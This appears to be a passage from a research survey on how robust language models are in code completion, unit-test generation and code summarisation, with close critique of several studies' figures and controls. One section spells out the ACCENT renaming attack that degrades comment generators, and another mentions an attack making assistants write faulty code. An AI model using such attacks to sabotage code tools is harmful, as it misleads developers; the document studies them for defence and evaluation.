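Most of these tests give the model the start of a self-contained function. Programmers more often work in the middle of a file, where a fill-in-the-middle model uses the code on both sides of the cursor. *Green AI* (2026) describes this setting as closer to real editing than writing from left to right. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 11,604 choices between pairs of completions from 1,642 programmers working in their own editors. Most of the requests were for fill-in-the-middle completions. The resulting ranking of ten models was almost uncorrelated with most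 of the standard benchmarks they compared it with.

Chat models had trouble with the format of these tasks. They often repeated code already in the file, so Chi and colleagues told them to repeat a little of the surrounding code on purpose and then removed the overlap automatically. On a test set, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 56.1% to 73.0% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. The programming problems were the same, so the low original scores mostly reflected the format.

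The cursor's position can also affect completions. Many models encode `():` as a single token. If a programmer pauses after typing `def main()`, the model receives a different token for the brackets. A colon never followed that token in training, because the tokenizer would have merged the two, so the model assigns the colon a low probability.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can continue code when the prompt ends inside a token. The task is very easy. The model is given a piece of code and the beginning of a copy, and is asked to finish the copy. Qwen3-32B continued correctly 88% of the time when the beginning ended between tokens and 5% when it ended inside one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. *Empowering Character-level Text Infilling by Eliminating Sub-Tokens* (2024) describes the same difficulty for fill-in-the-middle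 models.

Xu and colleagues deliberately chose places where a token was cut, so the 5% does not estimate how often completion fails in practice. Such places are common, though. With six of the seven tokenizers they examined, at least half of the punctuation marks in code ended inside a longer token. A sampling method that accounts for every way of dividing the end of the prompt into tokens raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 100% and required about one extra run of the model per completion.

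A completion tool often searches a project's other files for relevant code to add to the prompt, and the results may be out of date. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of this with 17 cases from five Python projects where a function's parameters had changed. Two models had to write a call to each function after seeing its old definition, its current one, both or neither.

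| Definition in the prompt | Outdated calls, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Outdated calls, GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Both | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Neither | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

When the prompt included neither definition, each model wrote only one correct call. The result with only the old definition is weak evidence of poor robustness, because a programmer who had seen only that definition would probably make the same mistake. The cases with both definitions are closer to a fair test, but the prompt didn't identify the newer one. Weng and colleagues also matched calls against fixed patterns instead of running them, and they stress that 17 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

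Other work on whole projects varies the added code less systematically. *Impact-driven Context Filtering For Cross-file Code Completion* (2025) reports that only a few of the retrieved pieces help and that some make the completion worse. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026), a better search method raised one model's exact matches on 2,139 Java tasks from 15.33% to 26.79%. These results show that the added code matters, but not whether a model can cope with harmless changes to it. *XOXO* (2025) tested such changes and found that an attacker could use them to make assistants write faulty code.

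Few tests reproduce real editing conditions, and Asgari and colleagues list completion among the tasks that need more metamorphic testing. CCTEST used only prompts that were valid Python, but code in an editor is often invalid until the programmer finishes typing. The programmer may also keep typing while the model generates a completion, so some completions no longer fit when they are ready. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) takes this problem into account for JetBrains editors. No published test seems to make controlled changes to the code after the cursor, although CARET's results suggest that this code contains useful information about the correct completion.

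Unfinished edits are hard to evaluate with unit tests because they may have no completion that passes. Suppose a programmer has renamed `total` to `count` at the top of `count_long` but has not yet changed `return total` at the bottom, and asks the model for the line in between. The function will crash whether the model writes `count = count + 1` or `total = total + 1`. Most programmers would want the first, but both would fail the unit tests.

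## Tests of unit-test generation

A model that writes unit tests can be robust in two largely unrelated senses. Its tests may catch faults well, or it may keep writing equally good tests after someone rewrites the code without changing what it does. Most research measures the first.

The usual measure is the mutation score. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, and plants one small fault in each. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Then

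mutation score = mutants killed / mutants made

In `count_long`, the tool might change `len(w) > n` to `len(w) >= n`. A test that expects 2 for the list `["a", "tree", "house"]` and the number 3 passes on both versions, because no word has exactly three letters. A test that expects 0 for the list `["cat"]` and the number 3 kills the mutant. The first test runs every line of the function, so code coverage would not reveal that it misses the change. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, found an extreme case in which generated tests covered every line and branch of a function but killed only 4% of its mutants.

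A high mutation score doesn't show that the model is stable. The model might write excellent tests for `count_long` but poor ones once the variable `total` is renamed `VAR_0`. Checking this means rewriting the code, asking the model for new tests and comparing the results. Only two published studies, both from 2026, appear to have done this with rewrites that keep the code's behaviour, and one of them concerns circuit designs rather than ordinary programs.

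### 22,374 edited programs

*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) tested eight models on Java and Python programs from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming exercises. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which are much newer than those in most robustness studies. Each model received a program without a description and had to write a set of tests that passed and ran as much of the code as possible. If the tests did not compile, the model had one chance to repair them.

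The team kept a program only if every test in the model's first suite passed. They continued until each model had 100 such programs in each language, split evenly among four length ranges. They then applied up to 14 kinds of edit to each program, producing 22,374 variants in total. The model wrote a new test suite for each variant in a fresh session.

Five kinds of edit change what the program does. They shift the end of a loop, swap "and" with "or", swap plus with minus, reorder the arguments of a function call, or give a variable a different role. The other nine should leave the behaviour unchanged. They insert an empty loop, an empty condition or an empty `else` block, rewrite `x < 10` as `!(x >= 10)`, add an unused parameter, give variables misleading names, add false comments in English or Mandarin, or remove all comments. To check this, the team ran each program's first suite on these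 nine versions and required every test to pass.

*Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025) describes harmless rewrites as a test of whether a model can handle a new form of the same function, and behaviour-changing edits as a test of whether it can handle a new function of similar complexity. Only the behaviour-changing edits should alter any expected outputs.

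| | Original program | Behaviour kept | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed | 100% (by selection) | 78.9% | 66.5% |
| Lines covered | 79.3% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Branches covered | 76.1% | 69.2% | 60.6% |
| Tests per program | 13.2 | 12.1 | 13.9 |
| Tests that match one in the first suite | | 18.1% | 29.3% |

Among the harmless edits, adding an unused parameter shortened the test suites most, to an average of 8.1 tests, and line coverage fell to 65.7%. Pass rates also differed widely between models. After harmless edits, 90.9% of GPT-5 Mini's tests passed, compared with 55.9% for Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. After behaviour-changing edits, the rates were 82.9% and 40.7%.

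Haroon and colleagues count two tests as matching if they run the same lines of code. They found fewer matches after harmless edits than after edits that changed the program's behaviour. The harmless edits were larger, affecting 2.4 lines on average against 1.0, and the team concludes that models respond to the size of an edit rather than its effect. But two suites that a model writes independently for the same program would also differ, and the paper doesn't report by how much.

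### The string-counting program

The paper's main example is a Python program that reads a number n and then n strings, groups the strings by length, and prints how many different ones there are. Its main loop begins like this:

```python
n = int(input())
count = 0
for _ in range(n):
    check = input()
```

GPT-5.2 wrote seven tests for this program. All of them passed, and they covered every line. The team then changed `range(n)` to `range(n - 1)`, so the program ignored the last string, and asked for a new suite. One of the new tests supplied ten different strings and expected 10. The edited program printed 9, so the test failed, although it would have passed on the original. In all, 82% of the new tests passed, and they covered 68% of the lines.

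The team then edited the original program without changing its behavior, by inserting `else: pass` after the code that handles strings of length 1. Only 80% of the tests in the new suite passed, and line coverage was 79%.

Haroon and colleagues argue that in the first case GPT-5.2 relied on the standard version of the program from its training data and ignored the code it was given. That explanation doesn't work for the second case, because adding `else: pass` didn't change the program's behavior, so tests based on an accurate memory of the original would have passed.

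### The missing control

Some of the fall from 100% to 78.9% would have occurred without the harmless edits, because of how the programs were selected. Suppose a model writes 13 tests per program and each has an independent 95% chance of being right. All 13 tests will pass for about 51% of programs (0.95¹³). If a tester keeps only those programs and asks for new suites for the same, unedited code, about 95% of the new tests will pass, which is five points lower than the original 100%.

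For some models the effect could be much larger. Claude 4.6 Sonnet needed 180 Java programs to reach 100 perfect suites, while Gemini 2.5 Flash needed 2,155 Python programs. Gemini's success rate was therefore under 5%. If every test had the same independent chance of passing, that rate would imply a chance of about 79% per test, almost exactly the average the team reports after harmless edits. The true chance on the selected programs is probably higher, since they are likely easier than the rejected ones. Also, 39% of the rejections were due to problems such as imports of tools that don't exist, not wrong expected values.

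Haroon and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to have each model write a second suite for the unedited program. The way they selected programs shows only that each model wrote a perfect suite once, although they call the selected programs a "flawless control group". They started a fresh session for every request, which stops earlier answers from influencing later ones but doesn't remove random variation.

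Older results give a rough idea of what the control might show. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), eleven models wrote tests for correct, unedited code without a description. Averaged over three sets of problems, 62.3% of the tests were right. On HumanEval, 84.8% of GPT-4's tests were right, but only 52.9% of its test suites were free of errors. Current models would surely do better on typical programs, because these models are from 2024 or earlier and the study left out problems that every model could solve. GPT-3.5 Turbo's tests also varied across five runs of the same prompts, even with greedy decoding.

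The selection also makes the models hard to compare, because each model has its own set of programs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's Python set contains less than 5% of the programs it tried, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet's Java set contains more than half.

The difference between the two groups of edits is better evidence than the fall from 100%, because both groups start from the same selected programs. Tests of code whose behaviour had changed passed 12 percentage points less often, so those edits probably caused some failures themselves. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's figures are hard to reconcile.

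### Counting the failures

According to the paper, the models wrote 119,163 tests for the behaviour-changed programs and 23,977 failed, which gives a pass rate of 79.9%, not 66.5%. The total appears to cover the whole experiment, since dividing it by the 8,585 programs gives 13.9 tests per program, the same as the reported average.

The pass rates of 66.5% and 79.9% could both be correct if the first is an average over suites. Suppose one suite has two tests that both fail and another has 18 that all pass. The average pass rate of the two suites is 50%, but 90% of the tests pass. Haroon and colleagues don't say whether they averaged over suites. This matters because 79.9% is slightly above the 78.9% they report for harmless edits. They don't give the total number of failures for harmless edits, so a like-for-like comparison isn't possible.

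Of the 23,977 failing tests, 23,737 passed on the original program. These tests also ran the edited part of the code, so the edit very likely caused the different results. The paper's claim that over 99% of failing tests match the original behaviour is based on these counts, though they give just under 99%.

Only 240 tests, or 0.2% of the total, failed on both versions, which is surprisingly few. After harmless edits, about a fifth of the tests failed, and most of those should also fail on the original program because it behaves the same way. If models often make such mistakes, the behaviour-changed programs should have produced thousands of tests that fail on both versions.

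Harmless edits, which are larger, may confuse models in a way that one-line changes don't. Or the 23,977 may leave out some failures, such as tests that crashed before checking a result. If 66.5% were the share of all tests that passed, about 39,900 would have failed, and the 23,737 would be only 59% of them.

### Memory, assumption or oversight

Even if the 99% figure is right, it doesn't show that the models had memorised the original programs. A behaviour-changing edit affects only about one line, so a model that misses the edit but interprets the rest correctly will write tests that fail on the edited program and pass on the original, even if it has never seen the original.

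A model may also notice the edit and take it for a bug. Haroon and colleagues treat the shortened loop as a new requirement, under which the last string is a marker rather than data. But a programmer who saw code read n and then loop n − 1 times would probably suspect a mistake. GPT-5.2 did fail to follow instructions, because the prompt asked for tests that pass on the code as given. In ordinary testing, though, a test that exposes a skipped string is useful.

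In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) count the same result as a success. They planted faults in 145 real code changes from three Python projects and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the faulty versions. They call a test "fault-revealing" if it fails on the faulty code and passes on the correct code, and "fault-enforcing" if it does the reverse.

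| Result on the edited code | Result on the original code | Haroon and colleagues | Charoosaei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 19.9% | 2.4–4.8% (fault-revealing) |
| Passes | Fails | Part of the 79.9% that pass | 8–17% (fault-enforcing) |
| Passes | Passes | Part of the 79.9% that pass | 41–70% |
| Fails | Fails | 0.2% | The rest |

Much of the difference in the top row probably comes from the rules for revising tests. Charoosaei and colleagues let the model revise a test up to six times until it passed on the faulty code, as many test-writing tools do, so the model usually had to change a test that caught the fault. The models in the CodeNet experiment could repair only tests that did not compile. The programs and faults also differ, and the real projects' own tests had already missed every fault that Charoosaei's team used.

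Several experiments suggest that models tend to write tests that follow the code they see. Huang and colleagues found that 34.8% of the tests models wrote after seeing faulty code passed on that code, compared with 26.3% of the tests models wrote after seeing a correct version. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) reports that tests written by five models caught about 25% of the faults in faulty programs when the models worked from the task description before any code existed, and about 14% when they wrote the tests after the faulty code.

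*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested whether four models could tell if an assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result, was correct. With the most detailed prompt, DeepSeek V3 accepted 55% of correct assertions when it saw correct code and 39% when it saw code with a planted fault. This drop suggests that the models did not rely mainly on what they remembered of the code's behaviour.

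They also replaced the names of tests and variables with neutral ones such as `test0` and `var0`, which left the tests' behaviour unchanged. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 47.1% with the most detailed prompt, and the code-specialised model Codestral's fell from 88.6% to 84.9%. This is close to a robustness test of a generator, but the models were judging existing assertions rather than writing new ones. The drop may also reflect lost information, since a name like `shouldThrowForExistingPath` indicates the expected result.

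Memorisation could plausibly still explain part of the results, because CodeNet is public and a model may recognise an original program but not its edited version. The program-repair evidence mentioned earlier, from *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, also suggests memorisation. It is based on two collections of real Java bugs.

Repeating the experiment on programs written after the models were trained would help to separate these explanations. If models still expected the unedited behaviour of programs they could not have seen, they would have to be overlooking the edits or taking them for bugs. Haroon and colleagues attribute GPT-5.2's fall to 56.2% after behaviour-changing edits to "memorization over-fitting", but they do not report such a test. A model unusually quick to treat odd code as a bug would produce the same result.

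### Assertions for rewritten circuits

The second study that rewrites code without changing its behaviour is *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*. SystemVerilog is a language for describing circuits, and its assertions do much the same job as unit tests. Engineers add them to a design, and a simulator or formal checking tool reports when the circuit violates one.

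Suppose a circuit sets x to y if a is true, and otherwise sets x to z if b is true. An assertion about the second assignment must require that a is false and b is true. If a model writes an assertion that mentions only b, the assertion is wrong, because x equals y when both are true.

The study used 40 short designs with 295 such assignments. Two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, wrote assertions for each design before and after three rewrites that left its behavior unchanged: reordering conditions joined by "and" or by "or", giving signals neutral names, and adding redundant parentheses. A program compared each assertion's condition with the reference by trying every combination of true and false values. This check accepts any logically equivalent condition, whereas a unit test checks only the inputs its author chose.

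| Model and rewrite | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reordering | 70.0% | 67.1% | 19 | 11 | 9.7% |
| Qwen, renaming | 69.8% | 68.8% | 21 | 18 | 10.2% |
| Qwen, parentheses | 69.8% | 58.6% | 45 | 12 | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek, reordering | 53.2% | 58.2% | 24 | 38 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek, renaming | 53.9% | 63.7% | 31 | 60 | 19.5% |
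| DeepSeek, parentheses | 53.9% | 49.8% | 43 | 31 | 27.0% |

Renaming raised DeepSeek's overall accuracy by almost ten points, but the model also failed in 31 of the 159 cases where it had originally succeeded. The CodeNet experiment could not detect such gains because it included only programs on which the model already had a perfect score.

Both models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the changes, but a trivial edit can still change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. Qwen's 21 losses and 18 gains for renaming look more like the effect of such switches than a general loss of ability. Its 45 losses and 12 gains for parentheses are harder to explain that way.

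The sample is small, and the assignments within one design are not independent of each other. The study accounted for this by resampling whole designs 10,000 times, which gave wide 95% intervals. The lowest loss rate is 9.7% (interval 2.6% to 19.3%), and the highest is 27.0% (17.1% to 36.9%). Of the six changes in overall accuracy, only Qwen's drop after the extra parentheses has an interval that excludes zero.

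A manual review of 30 lost answers found no scoring errors. In two, DeepSeek merged several assignments into one assertion, which broke the required format. Most of the others had faulty conditions, such as a missing requirement that an earlier branch be false. Both models are small and from 2024, and the study draws no conclusion about why they failed.

### Comments that mislead

Comments can change the tests that a model writes for a program, even though they don't change what the program does. Wang and colleagues noticed this while developing MutGen, a tool that uses information about surviving mutants to improve generated tests. The comment on one Java function that checks dates begins "You have to write a function", which they thought might lead the model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rewrite the function instead of testing it. The model also sometimes put the day before the month in its test dates,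 although the function expects the month first.

The test-generation tool MutGen removes all comments from the code and instead gives the model a summary of one to three sentences, which the same model writes from the source code. The team tested it on 204 Java functions, switching off one component at a time. After four rounds of test generation, using the original comments instead of summaries lowered the mutation score more than removing either the information about mutants or the step that repairs failing tests.

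This is good evidence that the summaries helped, but weaker evidence that the comments misled the model. The comment on the date function states the format "mm-dd-yyyy", so the wrong dates did not come from missing information. A summary may also help by drawing attention to the right details, even if the original comment did no harm. A version with neither comments nor summaries would have separated these effects, but the experiment did not include one. It also measured how well the tests caught faults rather than how much the tests changed.

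Incomplete comments may be a more common problem than misleading ones. *Doc2OracLL* (2024) examined cases in which models wrote wrong assertions for Java methods with documentation comments. In 55.6% of these cases, the comment was vague or left out part of the method's behaviour. Some comments contained only a marker pointing to another class's documentation.

Removing comments would also discard useful information. When Huang and colleagues added a task description to correct code, the share of correct tests rose from 62.3% to 73.9%. A direct test of misleading comments would keep the code fixed and compare the test suites a model writes when given a true comment, a false comment and no comment. The CodeNet experiment included both false comments and the removal of comments, but it had no repeated suites for the unedited programs, so it can't show how much of any drop the comments caused.

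## Tests of comment generation and code summaries

Comment generation is the hardest of the writing tasks to score because a comment can't be run, as code can, to check whether it is true. Most studies either compare the model's comment with a programmer's or have people or another language model rate it. EvaLooop checks the description indirectly, by testing code written from it.

### Overlap with a reference comment

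The most common score is BLEU, which is based on shared word sequences. For sequences of n words,

pₙ = matching n-word sequences / all n-word sequences in the model's comment

The usual version, BLEU-4, is the geometric mean of p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, with a penalty for comments shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference comment for `count_long` is "Count the long words in a list".

| Model's comment | Correct? | BLEU-4 |
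|---|---|---|
| "Returns how many strings exceed n characters" | Yes | 0 |
| "Count the long words and delete them" | No | 0.41 |

The first comment is right but shares no words with the reference. The second is wrong because the function deletes nothing, but both it and the reference take "count" and "long" from the function's name. The second comment matches 4 of 7 words, 3 of 6 pairs, 2 of 5 triples and 1 of 4 four-word sequences. The fourth root of the product of these four fractions is 0.41.

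Haque, Eberhart and colleagues had 30 professional programmers rate how similar a model's comments on 210 Java methods were to the reference comments (*Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization*, 2022). Of the metrics they tested, BLEU had one of the lowest correlations with these ratings. SentenceBERT had the highest, about 14% above BLEU's. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists, which gives credit for synonyms.

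*Out of the BLEU* (2022) describes an earlier finding that, when the scores of two sets of code summaries differ by less than two points out of 100, metrics such as BLEU do not reliably show which set people would prefer. Implementations of BLEU also differ, so *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) compared several variants with human ratings to find out which to use.

Metrics based on meaning can also be hard to interpret because even unrelated comments can score high. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, calculated BERTScore, which compares the representations of individual tokens. The median was 84 out of 100 for a model's comment and its reference, and 75 for two unrelated comments. A fall of three or four points is therefore a large part of the useful range, even though it looks minor on a scale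 of 100.

All these scores depend on the reference being a good comment. A metric called SIDE compares the generated comment with the code instead. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (2023) found that, of the metrics it tested, SIDE correlated most strongly with human judgement.

### Scoring by a language model

A language model used as a judge can accept a synonym and detect a false statement. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested five such judges on 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions. Three people also rated each summary. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

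GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of whether a summary covered the right content agreed with the median human rating at 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, compared with 0.81 and 0.69 among the human raters themselves. Its agreement was lower on conciseness and readability (0.29 to 0.44). The three Code Llama judges showed no real agreement with people on content.

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and newer judges may do better. A review, *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), lists one study in which the correlation between human and model scores ranged from 0.590 to 0.839. But *Bias in the Loop* (2026) warns that judges' decisions still depend on the model, task format and prompt wording. Human ratings can also be unreliable. Crupi and colleagues rejected an older dataset with ratings from 226 developers because agreement on content was only about 0.2.

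A model used as a judge can also lack robustness. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-4 Turbo had judged correct, rewrote them without changing their behaviour, and had the model judge them again. It changed its verdict on 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be chance, because the sample included only functions it had judged correctly the first time. The test covered judgments of code rather than comments, but a judge might also rate a comment lower after identifiers in the code are renamed, even if the comment is no worse than before.

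### An early attack on comment generators

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, introduced ACCENT, the renaming attack that Du and colleagues later included in their comparison. It works as follows:

1. For each name in a program, find the five names elsewhere in the dataset whose representations are most similar to it. A single-letter name simply gets another letter.
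2. Try each of the five, and keep the one that lowers the comment's BLEU score most.
3. Rank the program's names by this fall in BLEU, multiplied by how closely each name is related to the program as a whole.
4. Replace the top two or three names wherever they occur.

The team attacked five models trained specifically to write comments. All were encoder-decoder models, so the results are weak evidence about decoder-only models such as GPT. The table gives BLEU scores out of 100 with at most two names replaced.

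| Model | Java: before → after | Python: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 35.5 → 13.1 | 30.8 → 18.3 |
| Transformer | 44.6 → 13.2 | 33.2 → 18.9 |
| GNN (also reads the syntax tree) | 39.4 → 16.4 | 31.2 → 19.4 |
| CSCG (also learns to write code from comments) | 42.4 → 8.9 | 30.8 → 11.9 |
| Rencos (also looks up similar code) | 44.0 → 40.7 | 33.3 → 31.0 |

Part of each fall in score occurs because the attack chooses the names that most reduce word overlap, which a synonym can do without making the comment any worse. In one example, ACCENT renamed `remove` to `delete` and `index` to `index1`. Before the change, the Transformer's comment was "removes a member with the specified name from this object", which matched the reference exactly. Afterwards it began "deletes a refresh from the specified name". The attack did find a real fault, since "a refresh" is nonsense, but BLEU also counts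 "deletes" as an error and doesn't distinguish between the two.

As a defence, Zhou and colleagues proposed masked training. In each step, the model learns to write the reference comment from the original code and from a copy in which some randomly chosen names are blank. It minimises

λ × (error on the original) + (1 − λ) × (error on the masked copy)

where λ sets the balance between the two. The Transformer's score on attacked Java code rose from 13.2 to 40.1, and its score on ordinary code stayed about the same. Retraining on attacked programs raised the first score only to 18.1 and lowered the second from 44.6 to 34.1. Masking helped CSCG much less: its score under attack rose from 8.9 to 18.4, while its ordinary score fell from 42.4 to 35.4. The paper doesn't specify whether the attack searched for new names against the retrained models. If it reused the old ones, the gains may be too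 high, for the reason given earlier for ALERT.

### Removing names, structure or the whole body

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested larger models on Python functions from CodeXGLUE, changing one part of each function at a time. To hide a function's name, they replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so `get_vid_from_url` became `hfu_wje_gspn_vsm`. In another version, they replaced the name with that of a different function, such as `train`. In other versions, they removed all keywords, operators and punctuation, or deleted everything except the first line. The table shows BLEU scores for three of the four models.

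| Version | CodeT5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.7 | 19.2 | 22.4 |
| Function name hidden | 11.6 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| Function name misleading | 11.3 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| No keywords, operators or punctuation | 14.0 | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| First line only | 13.9 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

The last two changes destroy information about what the function does, so they don't test robustness, but they are useful for showing what the scores depend on. Llama 2 kept 81% of its original score without any of the function's body. CodeT5, the smallest model, scored higher with the name and no body than with the whole body and no name.

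Haldar and Hockenmaier trace this to the dataset. Programmers often repeat the words of a function's name in its comment, and the models' comments copied even more tokens from the code than the programmers' did. Scores rose with the share of the programmer's comment that also appeared in the code. When the programmer's comment and the code had no tokens in common, half of the models' comments got a BLEU score of zero.

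The larger models seem less dependent on the function's name than CodeT5, but BLEU is too crude to show by how much. Hiding the name lowered Llama 2 70B's score by only 1.2 points, less than the two points that *Out of the BLEU* treats as the minimum meaningful difference. The code given to the models also kept the names of variables and called functions, which can reveal much about what the function does. In the example above, the body still mentions YouTube addresses.

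### Hiding every name

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) hid the names of classes, methods and variables together. They used Python code from ClassEval, whose classes resemble ordinary software, and LiveCodeBench, which consists of competition problems. GPT-4o scored the summaries, and they converted its ratings to a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives each model's score on the original code, with the change after renaming in brackets.

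| Model | ClassEval, whole class | ClassEval, single methods | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 (−28.6) | 65.9 (−21.3) | 73.4 (−3.3) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 (−15.1) | 55.9 (−6.3) | 87.7 (−5.6) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 (−11.0) | 56.2 (−4.3) | 83.6 (−5.2) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 (−19.8) | 56.0 (−7.9) | 77.5 (+0.7) |

According to the paper's text, the average loss is about 9 to 12 points for ClassEval methods and under 3 for LiveCodeBench. In the table, the average loss for methods is 10 points, but GPT-4o's loss of 21 accounts for over half of the total, and the other three models lost between 4 and 8. The table's average for LiveCodeBench is 3.4, which differs from the text because Llama 4's score after renaming is 80.2 in the text and 78.2 in the table.

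Le and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two benchmarks to the names used in their code. The median variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval and two in LiveCodeBench, where names like `a` and `n` carry little information to begin with. A competition solution also tends to follow a familiar algorithm that a model can recognise from its structure.

One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o identified the game from the original code, but when the names were hidden, it described updates to a grid and its neighbouring cells, line by line. That description isn't false, but it scores badly because the judge's prompt, as printed in the paper, contains the reference summary and the model's summary but not the code. The judge could therefore measure only how much of the reference's meaning the model's summary preserved, and the reference describes what the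 programmer intended.

GPT-4o was also judging its own summaries. A preference for its own style might explain why its method summaries scored about ten points higher than any others before renaming. It would not easily explain why its scores fell after renaming, since GPT-4o wrote both sets of summaries.

### Unreadable code and program graphs

Two further projects developed methods meant to improve how models summarise code with uninformative names. For this report, their measurements of existing models are more useful than the methods.

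Zeng, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning*, tested five commercial and open models on 2,000 Python functions. They replaced names with labels such as `var_1`, or inserted dead code and unused calculations. They compared the generated summaries with reference summaries using BLEU and SentenceBERT similarity, both out of 100.

| Model | BLEU: original → renamed | Similarity: original → renamed | Similarity with dead code |
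|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.7 → 12.8 | 62.1 → 52.1 | 57.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.4 → 12.8 | 62.1 → 53.2 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 → 14.5 | 62.9 → 53.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.7 → 17.2 | 64.2 → 55.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-Max | 15.7 → 13.0 | 62.7 → 51.2 | 57.4 |

Renaming lowered similarity by 9 to 12 points, but BLEU fell by less than two points for four of the five models. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, similarity fell from 60.8 to 51.4 while BLEU rose from 12.0 to 12.3, so a reader who saw only BLEU would have concluded that renaming did the model no harm.

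The dead-code result is easier to interpret as a weakness, because inserting code hides no information. But scores fell by less, 3 to 5 points, and a comment that mentions the inserted calculations may still be accurate. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to reason step by step, or to criticise and improve its first answer, lowered its scores on both original and renamed code.

Zeng and colleagues then trained small models on original code together with versions that had fewer and fewer informative names. With ordinary training, the similarity score of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B fell from 61.2 on original code to 37.7 on renamed code. Adding renamed functions to the training data raised the score on renamed code to 51.5, and the team's more elaborate method, RoFTCodeSum, raised it to 53.1, so most of the gain came from the extra data. On original code, the small model and GPT-4o had nearly equal similarity scores,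 but the small model scored about nine BLEU points higher, probably because it had learned the style of the dataset's comments.

Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding*, gave models a graph of each program as well as its text. The graph links parts of the program by syntax, execution order and data flow. Their method, CGBridge, compresses the graph into 32 extra inputs for a language model, which stays unchanged. A judge model rated each summary from 0 to 4 based on the code, without a reference summary.

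| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Original names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 2.78 | 2.71 | −2.5% |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 2.83 | 2.40 | −15.2% |
| Graph added to the prompt as text | 2.96 | 2.13 | −28.4% |
| CGBridge | 3.23 | 3.22 | −0.3% |

CGBridge was the most stable, but the unmodified model was nearly as stable. This differs greatly from the falls that Le and colleagues measured, possibly because of the judges. A judge given the code but no reference can give a high rating to an accurate line-by-line description. If the judge saw the version with random names, it may also have failed to detect what the description left out. The two studies also used different models and programs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

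The two projects have conflicting findings on whether fine-tuning makes a model more dependent on names. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning increased the loss from 4.1% to 17.2% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder. Zeng and colleagues, who measured similarity to a reference, found that ordinary fine-tuning reduced the loss from 26 points to 14. Scoring both sets of summaries with both metrics would show how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of metric.

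### Whether renaming is a fair test

Asgari and colleagues count renaming as a standard change that preserves meaning. For a program's behaviour that is correct, but a comment often describes its purpose as well. Zhou and colleagues give an example:

```
float avg_velocity(float distance, float time) {return distance/time;}
float density(float mass, float volume) {return mass/volume;}
```

The two functions perform the same calculation, yet they need different comments. If the names were `f`, `a` and `b`, nobody could tell which comment was right, and "divides the first number by the second" would be the best available answer. A model that gives this answer is not making a mistake, because the evidence for a more specific comment has been removed. The results from ClassEval and LiveCodeBench fit this view, since performance fell most where names had carried the most information. None of the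 five studies of comment generators asked programmers to summarise the renamed code, so there is no human baseline for judging how large a fall is reasonable.

The case for renaming is that people need summaries of such code. Zeng and colleagues mention decompiled programs, which have lost their original names, and malware whose authors have disguised it. A low score on renamed code can help someone choose a model for this work, even if a human expert would also struggle, but it measures ability on a harder task rather than robustness.

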